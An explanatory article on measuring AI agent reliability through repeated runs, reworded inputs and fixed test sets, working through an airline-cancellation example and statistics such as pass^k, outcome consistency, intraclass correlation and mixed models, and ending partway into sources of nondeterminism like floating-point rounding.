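# Measuring the Reliability of AI Systems with Repeated Runs, Perturbed Inputs and Fixed Test Sets

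## What a reliability test of an AI system compares

A reliability test measures whether an AI system gives the same result when someone repeats a request, rewords it, or sends it again after an update. The usual score for an AI system is the share of test items it gets right, but two systems with the same score can differ greatly in how consistent their results are. Much of the recent work concerns agents. An agent is a language model (a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece) inside a larger program that lets it use tools over several steps, for instance to look up a reservation and then cancel it.

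### One cancellation, tested three ways

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline with a written policy. Customers may cancel any ticket within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, they may cancel a business ticket, but an economy ticket only if they bought travel insurance and have a reason it covers, such as illness. The cancellation tool cancels whatever reservation the agent names without checking these rules, so the agent must apply them itself.

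Suppose a customer with a three-day-old economy ticket and no insurance writes, "Please cancel my booking, my plans have changed." The agent should refuse. A tester sends this message five times, each time with a fresh copy of the airline's database and no record of the earlier conversations. The agent refuses three times and cancels twice. The tester then tries "I've decided against this trip, so take me off the flight" five times, and the agent refuses once. Some weeks later, the model's developer releases a new version. The tester sends the original message five more times, and the agent refuses every time.

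These numbers are invented, though Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use nearly the same illustration: an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts. Their worry is that two customers in the same position get opposite answers, which hurts the airline's reputation and may expose it to legal claims. The tester in the example has made three comparisons:

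- Same system, same input. The tester changes nothing and looks for run-to-run variation, meaning differences in outcome between runs of the same system on the same input.
- Same system, changed input. The tester changes the wording and leaves the customer's situation alone. This is a perturbation, a change to the input or the environment that should leave the correct result unchanged.
- Changed system, same input. The tester looks for a regression, a loss of previously correct behaviour after a system changes. (The statistical method of that name has nothing to do with it.)

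Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced the study in a post, *New Paper*, which recommends testing agents over multiple runs, under different conditions, and again as models and environments change. They liken the common practice of running a benchmark once to testing a car once in perfect weather and then declaring it safe.

Rewording tests and before-and-after tests both depend on repeated runs. If the tester had sent each message only once, a refusal before the rewording and a cancellation after it would have been weak evidence that the wording mattered, because this agent gives both answers to the same message. The more the results vary between runs, the larger a difference must be before the tester should attribute it to the wording or the update.

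### What has to stay the same

A task is one test item with a defined way to decide success, and a run is one complete attempt by a system at one task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial". As a check on a task, it suggests that two experts in the field, working separately, should agree on whether an attempt passed.

The grader decides whether a run succeeded. It can be a rule, a program, a person or another model. τ-bench uses a program, which compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct end state and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. For the uninsured economy ticket, the correct end state is an unchanged reservation. A language model can judge subtler matters, such as tone, but its verdicts may also vary, as Anthropic notes. If the grader reads the same conversation twice and passes it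 only once, the tester will see variation that the agent didn't cause.

"The same system" means more than the same model. It includes the scaffold, the program around the model that supplies tools, prompts and the control loop, so any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together. It also includes the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable token, which reduces variation between runs but doesn't always remove it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies ideas from psychological testing to AI, adds that retrieval settings, safety layers and the length of text a model can take in alter behaviour, and concludes that a test protocol must specify all such conditions. If the airline keeps the model but edits one sentence of the agent's standing instructions, it has changed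 the system and should rerun its old tests.

It can also be unclear what counts as "the same input". In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, following a written instruction but improvising the wording. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so the customer makes the same request in slightly different words from run to run. They count these as repeated runs because the instruction is the same, and they regard the varied wording as an advantage because real customers vary too. That seems reasonable, but when outcomes differ between runs, the tester cannot easily tell whether the agent is unstable or sensitive to phrasing. A stricter test would replay the customer's exact words, at least until the agent's replies diverge and the script stops making sense.

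The line between a perturbation and a change to the system or the task is not always clear. Rabanser and colleagues count changes to the agent's environment as perturbations, such as a database that returns its fields in another order or writes dates in another format. They also inject faults, such as a tool that times out. If the airline permanently reorders its database fields, its engineers would probably call this a system update. Either description is acceptable as long as the tester records what changed. But the tester must not change the task by accident. For an insured customer, replacing "my plans have changed" with "I can't travel" may suggest illness, which would change the right answer.

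To compare versions of a system, a tester needs a fixed test set, meaning tasks, reference answers and grading rules that don't change between versions. Engineers also call it a frozen corpus or a golden set. Keeping the set fixed conflicts with keeping it correct. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark that follows the design of τ-bench, notes that the original has been revised since its release and still contains tasks that nobody can solve or that have no stable right answer. Repairing such tasks improves the test, but scores from before and after the repair no longer measure quite the same thing. To compare the versions, the tester has to rerun the old system on the repaired set, if that system is still available.

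### Reading a grid of runs

Here are five airline tasks with five runs of each, again with invented results.

| Task | Correct result | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Per-task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business ticket, a month old | Cancel | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
| Economy ticket from this morning | Cancel | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 80% |
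| Economy ticket, three days old, no insurance | Refuse | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | 60% |
| Economy ticket with insurance, customer is ill | Cancel | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | 60% |
| First flight of the trip already flown | Hand over to a human | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |
| Share of tasks passed | | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Each row gives a per-task success rate, which is the probability that the system succeeds on that task, estimated from repeated runs. Accuracy is the average of these rates over the test set, here (100 + 80 + 60 + 60 + 0) / 5 = 60%. A tester who went through the set only once would have reported the result in a single column, anywhere from 40% to 80%.

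The rows also show different kinds of failure that the average combines. The agent failed the partly flown trip in all five runs, perhaps because it doesn't know the rule or because the task is broken. When a capable model fails a task in every one of many runs, Anthropic advises testers to suspect the task first. The agent can evidently do the two tasks at 60%, but it passed each in only three of the five runs. Only the business ticket passed in all five, and five runs are too few to guarantee that a sixth would pass. Measures such as pass^k, the probability that all k runs on a task succeed, averaged over tasks, reflect the difference between passing every run and passing only some.

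A much cruder agent might cancel every booking a customer asks it to cancel. In every run, it would pass the tasks with the business ticket, this morning's ticket and the ill customer's ticket, and fail the other two. Its accuracy would also be 60%, and it would be perfectly consistent, even on the two tasks it gets wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that is 60% accurate and always fails on the same tasks is far easier to manage than one that succeeds unpredictably 60% of the time on every task. An airline using the first agent can find out which requests it mishandles and send those to staff. With the second, nobody can tell in advance which uninsured customer will get a cancellation. The first agent's advantage depends on the airline recognising the bad cases before the agent acts. Otherwise, predictable failures do as much harm as random ones.

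### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and validity

The cancel-everything agent helps distinguish four properties. Accuracy means being right on average. Reliability, in the narrow sense used in measurement theory, means getting the same result again under the same conditions. The agent is perfectly reliable in this sense, so a tester who compared its runs with one another but not with the airline's policy would find nothing wrong.

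Other writers use "reliability" more broadly, which causes much confusion. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the US standards institute's risk framework, uses an international standard's definition, the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. An agent that is always wrong does not perform as required, so it is unreliable by that definition, however steady its answers are. Rabanser and colleagues use the word for several properties. They use "consistency" for what measurement theory calls reliability, and add robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its chance of success) and safety (how much harm its failures do). The narrow sense is useful because it separates whether an agent's answers stay the same from whether they are right, and the two problems have different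 remedies.

NIST describes robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". An agent that refuses every time a customer writes "cancel my booking" but cancels every time a customer writes "take me off the flight" is reliable but not robust. An agent that refuses in about three runs of five, however the customer phrases the request, is robust but not reliable. A robust agent can still perform poorly. The cancel-everything agent ignores phrasing, so it stays at 60% however the requests are reworded.

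Validity is a property of the test, not the agent. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the standard definition of construct validity, which is whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it claims to measure, and says that people who evaluate AI systems have paid it little attention. Suppose the airline's test set held only the three tasks where cancelling is correct. The cancel-everything agent would score 100% in every run, under every rewording, and after any update that left its habit unchanged. If the airline then told its managers that the agent follows the cancellation policy, the claim would be false, and repeating the test would not reveal the mistake. Anthropic recommends including both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, which would have exposed this agent.

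Graders can also make a test less valid. The τ-bench policy requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. A program that compares databases cannot detect whether this happened, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success. A refusal is even harder to grade this way, because an agent that crashes before doing anything also leaves the reservation unchanged. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) divides success at such work into three attributes: whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether it was right to commit to the action. A grader may track some of these attributes much better than others, and even a perfectly repeatable grader may miss one entirely.

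### Where the ideas come from

Psychologists have long estimated the reliability of a test by giving it to the same people twice and seeing how closely the scores agree, which is called test-retest reliability. In classical test theory, a test is reliable to the extent that differences in scores reflect real differences between the people who took it rather than chance. When an AI system is tested, tasks take the place of people and runs take the place of sittings. Reliability is then the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs. Repeated runs also avoid a problem with retesting people, who may remember the questions, because an agent that starts afresh has no memory of earlier runs.

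Before-and-after testing on a fixed set comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun existing tests after each change to find out what they have broken. Anthropic distinguishes these tests, called regression tests, from capability tests. A capability test should start with a low pass rate, so that developers have something to improve. A regression test checks whether the agent still handles everything it used to, so its pass rate should stay near 100%. Once the agent has mastered a capability task, developers can move it to the regression tests. When a previously passing test fails in conventional software, a change has usually broken something. An agent may fail a task it previously passed only because its results vary from run to run. This makes it harder to count negative flips, the tasks that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

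In safety-critical engineering, a system should meet stated requirements before anyone relies on it. According to Rabanser and colleagues' summary of these standards, aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and equipment makers test their hardware under extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. Engineers in these fields define reliability as the chance that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions of use. They can apply this definition only if they can say what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what limits it will operate within.

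Rabanser and colleagues think none of these assumptions holds yet for agents. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route or meet web pages and instructions that no designer foresaw, and the software and users around it keep changing. They therefore offer their metrics as a working way to measure agents now, and note that software reliability engineering also started by counting defects, well before it had a formal theory.

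## The statistics of repeated runs

Most measures of run-to-run variation start from a grid of passes and failures like the one for the five airline tasks. Two more invented agents help show how the measures differ. Both attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run. Both have an accuracy of 0.80. A tester who ran each agent once on every task would see A pass eight and B pass about eight, and would probably conclude that they were equally good.

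A tester runs each of n tasks T times. For a given task, c is the number of runs that passed, p is the true success rate, and p̂ = c/T is the tester's estimate of p. The formulas in this section treat runs of the same task as independent, which is roughly right if each run starts afresh.

### pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do, both averaged over tasks. A task with success rate p contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k and p^k to pass^k. Retrying makes no difference to agent A, so both measures stay at 0.80 for any k. For agent B, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5 > 0.999, while pass^5 is 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33.

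Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on what happens to a failed run. A programmer with good automated tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 is the relevant measure. An airline using an agent to handle cancellations can't discard the failures in this way. If five customers in the same position write in, all five runs need to be right, so pass^5 is the relevant measure. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat pass@k as an optimistic bound on an agent's performance and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

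Accuracy alone does not determine pass^k. If accuracy is a, pass^k can be as low as a^k, when every task has the same success rate (agent B), or as high as a, when every task either always passes or always fails (agent A). Anyone who estimates pass^5 by raising an 80% leaderboard score to the fifth power is therefore assuming that the agent behaves like B.

Bjarnason and colleagues give formulas for estimating both measures from a grid of runs. The formulas use C(a, b), the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a.

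pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(T − c, k) / C(T, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(T, k)

Suppose an agent passes a task in 8 of 10 runs. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of those runs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only passes. The estimate of pass^5 for this task is therefore 56/252 = 0.22. Plugging the observed pass rate into p^5 instead gives 0.8^5 = 0.33.

The counting formula is preferable even though it gives 0.22 here and the shortcut's answer is exactly right if the true success rate is 0.8. The tester doesn't know the true rate, and so has to judge a formula by how it does over all the results the agent could have produced. An agent with p = 0.8 passes all ten runs about 11% of the time, for example, and nine of them about 27% of the time. Averaged over all the possible results, the counting formula gives 0.33, which is the true value, and the shortcut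 gives 0.41. The shortcut overshoots because the fifth power curves upward, so lucky results raise the estimate by more than unlucky ones lower it. The counting formula has no such bias, because any particular group of five runs has a probability of p^5 of containing only passes, and averaging over groups doesn't change that. For pass@k, the corresponding shortcut makes the agent look worse than it is.

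The formulas only work if T is at least k. When T equals k, each task counts as either 0 or 1, which makes the result very noisy. In the airline grid, with five runs per task, pass^5 is 0.20 because only the business ticket passed every run, and pass@5 is 0.80. One failed run on the business ticket would have reduced pass^5 to zero. A steady estimate of pass^5 requires considerably more than five runs per task, or a lot of tasks.

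When k is 1, both measures reduce to accuracy. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers report only "pass@1", too often from a single run, and rarely give the number of runs used.

### Outcome consistency

pass^k mixes consistency with accuracy. An agent that fails every task in every run has a pass^5 of 0, although its results never vary. Outcome consistency is a score from 0 to 1 for how far repeated runs of a task agree, whether in success or in failure. In the version of their study for the machine learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues define it for one task as (2p − 1)² and average this over tasks.

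The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². Two runs of a task agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and doubling this and subtracting 1 also gives (2p − 1)². A score of 0 therefore means that two runs agree no more often than two fair coin flips. Agent A scores 1. Agent B scores 0.6² = 0.36, because two of its runs agree 68% of the time.

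A tester has to use p̂ in place of p, and this biases the score upward. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, and the variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/T. So the average value of the estimate is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/T

The second term is the bias. Rabanser and colleagues use five runs, which makes the bias 0.2 for a task with p = 0.5. An agent that flips a coin on every task would score 0.2 on average when it should score 0. Agent B would score about 0.49 when it should score 0.36, and agent A would still score 1. Using few runs therefore inflates the scores of inconsistent agents and narrows the gap between them and consistent ones, so a score from five runs can't be fairly compared with a score from twenty.

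The tester can correct the score by taking the share of pairs of runs that agree, doubling it and subtracting 1. If a task passed in three of five runs, three of the ten pairs have two passes and one has two failures, so the share is 0.4. The corrected score is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, compared with an uncorrected 0.04. The average over many tasks is right, even though a negative score for a single task looks odd.

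Anyone who quotes an outcome consistency score should also check which formula produced it. Princeton University's *Methodology*, the web page that documents the metrics, gave a different one in a copy from March 2026:

1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂) + ε)

Here s² is the sample variance of the task's outcomes, calculated with a divisor of T − 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For pass-or-fail outcomes, s² always equals p̂(1 − p̂) × T/(T − 1), so the ratio of s² to p̂(1 − p̂) is T/(T − 1) for every task with mixed results. With five runs, the ratio is 1.25 and the formula gives −0.25. Negative scores are then set to 0. The page describes p̂(1 − p̂) as the maximum variance for that success rate, which would make the ratio the share of the possible variance that occurred, but a pass-or-fail outcome with a given success rate has only one possible variance.

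A task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 otherwise, so four passes in five score the same as three in five. The average is therefore the share of tasks on which every run agreed. This share falls as the tester adds runs, because each new run is another chance for disagreement. Agent B would score about 0.33 with five runs per task and about 0.01 with twenty, even though the agent is the same.

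The February 2026 preprint by Rabanser and colleagues gives the same ratio. The ICML version uses (2p̂ − 1)², and its acknowledgements thank four readers for spotting a mistake in an earlier preprint's outcome consistency calculation, but don't describe the mistake. Scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be separate from raw accuracy. Outcome consistency is only partly separate, because an agent with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy this floor is 0.36, which leaves plenty of room for agents to differ, but at 98% it is 0.92. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent is trivially consistent, but argue that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. That is a fair answer for agents at 60% or 80% accuracy, but the metric becomes much less useful well before accuracy reaches 100%.

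Two runs can also reach the same outcome in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues therefore average outcome consistency with two other scores, one for the agent's actions and one for its use of resources. Half of the action score compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other half compares the order of the actions. Suppose one successful run looks up the booking, checks the policy and cancels, and another does the first two steps in reverse. The first half is 1 because both runs used the same actions. The second half is 1/3 because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps. The resource score falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more relative to their averages. The order of steps matters to a company that has to audit its agent, but Rabanser and colleagues note that varied paths may be desirable in creative work.

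### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting the intraclass correlation (ICC) alongside accuracy. It depends on two variances. The between-task variance, σ_b², is the variance of p across tasks. The within-task variance, σ_w², is the average of p(1 − p). The ICC is the between-task share of the total:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

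Agent A has a success rate of 1 on eight tasks and 0 on the other two. Its variance between tasks (σ_b²) is 0.16 and its variance within tasks (σ_w²) is 0, so its ICC is 1. Agent B has a success rate of 0.8 on all ten tasks, so σ_b² is 0, σ_w² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and its ICC is 0. In this example, the ICC separates the two agents as far as it can. Mustahsan and colleagues use a scale from medical research, on which an ICC of 0.75 or more is good reliability and one below 0.5 is poor.

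The ICC is a ratio, so it can be low just because its numerator, the between-task variance σ_b², is small. If an agent C solves every task 98% of the time, its success rate doesn't vary between tasks, so σ_b² and the ICC are both 0. That is the lowest reliability on the medical scale, yet two runs of C on the same task agree 96% of the time, and C passes five runs in a row with probability 0.98^5 ≈ 0.90.

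| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-task success rates | 1 on eight tasks, 0 on two | 0.80 on all ten | 0.98 on all ten |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| ICC | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Mustahsan and colleagues argue that when a developer considers replacing one component agent with another, a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. Replacing B with C is a counterexample. Accuracy improves on every task and the within-task variance falls from 0.16 to about 0.02, but the ICC stays at 0, so by their rule the developer should distrust the improvement.

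The ICC can also rise when an agent gets worse. Suppose an update to agent C breaks one of the ten tasks completely and leaves the other nine at 98%. Accuracy falls to 0.88 and pass^5 to 0.81. But the ICC rises from 0 to 0.83, which counts as good on the scale, because the tasks now differ greatly in success rate.

On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, Mustahsan and colleagues found that GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.30, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63. They read this as a gain in consistency as well as capability. GPT-5 is clearly better on these questions, but the variances they publish imply that its outcomes vary more from run to run. Two GPT-5 runs on the same question disagree about 19% of the time, while two GPT-4o runs disagree only about 9% of the time because both nearly always fail.

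So the rule uses the ICC to answer two questions that need other statistics. You need the standard error of the difference between the agents to tell whether an accuracy gain is real, and σ_w² to tell whether the new agent is more predictable. Mustahsan and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting σ_w² alongside the ICC, and they acknowledge that a low ICC can mean that the tasks don't vary enough in difficulty. The ICC measures how well one run of a task predicts the next compared with guessing from the agent's overall accuracy. For agent C, the first run doesn't improve on that guess, which is already very good.

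Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate of the ICC is also biased. They estimate σ_b² by the variance of the task means. With few runs, these means differ partly by chance, which adds σ_w²/T to the estimate. For agent B with five runs per task, the estimated ICC would be about 0.17, although the true value is 0. This bias would explain why their ICC shrinks as they add runs, for instance from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64 for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean. The standard estimator subtracts σ_w²/T from the variance of the task means, which removes most of the bias.

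### More tasks or more runs

The same two variances determine how far to trust an accuracy score. Suppose a tester draws n tasks at random from a large pool and runs each T times. The average result on one task varies by σ_b² because of which task came up, and by σ_w²/T because of how its runs went. Averaging over n tasks divides both parts by n:

Var(accuracy) = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

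A common mistake is to treat all nT runs as independent, which gives a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/(nT)). For agent A with five runs per task, this pooled formula gives √(0.16/50) = 0.057. But A's five runs on a task always agree, so the fifty runs provide only ten independent results, and the correct standard error is √(0.16/10) = 0.126. With 500 runs per task, the pooled formula would give 0.006, but the correct standard error would still be 0.126.

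The pooled formula is correct for agent B, whose tasks are all alike. In general, it understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (T − 1) × ICC, and calculating this factor is probably the most practical use of the ICC. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula in their advice on confidence intervals and the correct decomposition on the next page. The intervals they report for their own experiments are far too wide to have come from the pooled formula.

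The decomposition also shows how to divide a limited number of runs between tasks and repeats. If a tester can do only 400 runs, nT is 400 however they are divided, so the second term is fixed at σ_w²/400. The first term shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example in which σ_b² is five times σ_w². A hundred tasks with four runs each then give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with forty runs each. By the same arithmetic, 400 tasks with one run each would reduce the standard error by almost half compared with the hundred-task design.

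That last design is the best one for estimating accuracy, but it cannot measure consistency. With one run per task, p̂ is always 0 or 1, so every agent gets a perfect outcome consistency score and the tester cannot separate σ_w² from σ_b². Measuring consistency takes at least two runs of each task. Two are enough to estimate the average disagreement between runs if there are plenty of tasks, since the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree is an unbiased estimate of 2σ_w². Estimating pass^5 takes at least five runs. Identifying which tasks are unstable takes more than five, because an agent with an 80% success rate on a task will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time.

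The work required can also affect the choice between more runs and more tasks. An extra run needs only computing time, while somebody has to write a new task, work out the correct result and check that an agent can reach it. Once a tester has used every available task, more runs are the only way left to reduce the variance.

If two agents have attempted the same tasks, the tester should compare them task by task. A hard task counts against both agents, so much of the between-task variance cancels. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for this comparison, which uses only the tasks where the agents' results differ.

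### Accuracy on these tasks or on tasks like them

Agent A's standard error of 0.126 measures uncertainty about how A would perform on tasks it has not attempted. If only the ten tasks in the test set matter, the term σ_b²/n disappears and the variance is σ_w²/(nT). This is zero for A because it solves the same eight tasks on every run.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the performance on a fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, the performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. Evaluators usually report one number without saying which of the two they mean, and often give it an error bar that suits only the other kind of accuracy.

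A popular method builds intervals from the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that these intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Running each item more times makes both estimates more precise. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, an agent that always solves seven of the ten tasks that agent A attempted is certainly worse than A on those ten tasks, but whether it is worse on airline requests in general depends on how much one infers from a single task.

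The choice of accuracy measure depends on the decision. An engineer who wants to know whether an update broke anything on a fixed test set needs benchmark accuracy, and should include only the variation between runs in its standard error. A manager who wants to know how the agent will handle next month's customers needs at least generalized accuracy. Even that may not be enough, because the formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from some population, and people who build tests select tasks for many different reasons. No standard error accounts for the difference between benchmark tasks and real-world use. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, caution that generalizing to new benchmark-like tasks doesn't establish that a benchmark represents real-world use.

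### Mixed models and small samples

Even the correct formula is unreliable for ten tasks, because it assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which they do only when there are enough tasks. Agent A's 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05, although a success rate can't exceed 1. An agent that passed every run would get a standard error of zero, even though ten tasks are too few to show that it never fails.

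Keller and colleagues examine an alternative, the generalized linear mixed model. It doesn't average the results first. It treats each run as a pass or failure whose probability depends on the agent and the task, and in its simplest form it looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the agent + effect of the task

The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each agent but treats the task effects as random draws from a common distribution. Fitting the model means estimating the spread of that distribution as well as each task's effect.

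Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, the mixed models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to the simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because mixed models make extra assumptions, which can be wrong. For example, they usually assume that task effects follow a bell curve, but agent A always passes eight of its tasks and always fails the other two, which is far from a bell curve. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions.

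They also produce a variance decomposition as a by-product. In NIST's example, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two kinds of problem from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard: word problems about simple tables, and judgements on whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question and differed more between questions, which is closer to the pattern of agent A. Their results on the logic problems were closer to the pattern of agent B, a difference that the average doesn't show.

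The estimated task effects can also help to find faulty items. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST's estimates of difficulty for the models were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the writers' labels may be inaccurate even for people.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller, offers a simpler approach for evaluators who don't want to fit a model. According to Mustahsan and colleagues, Miller derives estimators and error formulas for language model evaluations and recommends protocols for repeated sampling. They cite the paper for the rule that an evaluator should work with the average of each task instead of pooling individual runs. Agent A's two standard errors illustrate this rule. Miller's approach is probably enough when there are several hundred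 tasks and one question to answer, and a reader can check the results with a calculator.

In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) agree that error bars and simple significance tests are a good start, but think the assumptions behind them often fail. Their main concern is small samples, because a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so testers may have fewer than 20 results per evaluation. A common rule of thumb for conventional tests is to have 20 to 30 in each group. The data are also layered, with runs inside tasks, tasks inside topics and topics inside broader domains, and averaging at each layer loses information about the variation below it.

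HiBayES fits all these layers in one model and uses information from each to estimate the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an agent passes five runs of five on one task and three of five on another, and its other tasks cluster around 80%. The raw estimates for the two tasks are 1.0 and 0.6. The model pulls both towards 0.8, since results this far apart are quite likely by chance. If the other tasks were split between constant success and constant failure, as agent A's are, it would pull them much less. Partial pooling makes estimates from a few runs more stable, but a single broken task among many that work will look better than it should until the tester has run it enough times.

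HiBayES is a Bayesian method, so it also produces a probability distribution for each quantity. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a safety rule that treats a model as dangerous if it answers more than 25% of certain questions correctly. Few people would consider a score of 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. With a distribution, an evaluator can state the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% and decide how much risk to accept. The evaluator must also choose prior distributions, which describe their beliefs before seeing the data, and check that the fitting procedure worked. Luettgau and colleagues consider this quality control demanding, but no easier for conventional tests, which always produce a result and don't indicate when it is inappropriate.

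Hardy and colleagues add the scaffold to this kind of statistical model, alongside tasks and runs, and their results qualify the advice to spend a budget on new tasks. They analysed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks to measure how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying language models. They define reliability as the share of variance in the models' scores that reflects lasting differences between models. One source of error is that some models happen to suit some scaffolds. If a benchmark used only two scaffolds, and this effect varied as much as the models' real abilities, the reliability of the ranking could not exceed 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. Adding tasks averages out only the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

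In their data, adding unlimited new tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its own scaffold, already had a reliability of 0.94 or more, because the match between model and scaffold is then part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. Drawing tasks from more benchmarks helped more than adding tasks. For ranking models across diverse tasks, they project a reliability of 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number of tasks is spread over nine.

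These figures describe rankings, and an agent with a stable rank may still give two customers opposite answers. Hardy and colleagues could say little about this inconsistency because few leaderboard entries included repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task. Their statistical model therefore cannot separate run-to-run variation from any effect specific to one combination of model, scaffold and task.

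## Why identical inputs give different outputs

The formulas for repeated runs assume randomness but don't depend on its source. Some of the randomness is deliberate, and a tester can switch it off by setting the temperature to 0. The rest comes from rounding errors, other users' traffic and the tools an agent uses, and it remains at temperature 0.

### Random sampling

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. If token i has score z_i, then

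probability of token i = exp(z_i / temperature) / (sum of exp(z_j / temperature) over all tokens j)

Suppose the airline agent's next token is either "refuse", with a score of 2, or "cancel", with a score of 1, and no other token is likely. At temperature 1 the agent refuses 73% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 it refuses 88% of the time. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

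The random picks come from a number generator that starts from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same series of numbers. A fixed seed should therefore make runs repeatable even at temperature 1, provided that a request gets the same random numbers and the same scores each time. Servers handle many requests at once, and a request may change places in the queue. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system for repeatable inference (running a trained model), therefore ties the generator to the request rather than to its place in the queue. It is harder to keep the scores the same than the random numbers.

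### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that language models commonly use. In BF16, the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. Take the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078125
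- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds down to 1

In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers, though not for all numbers.

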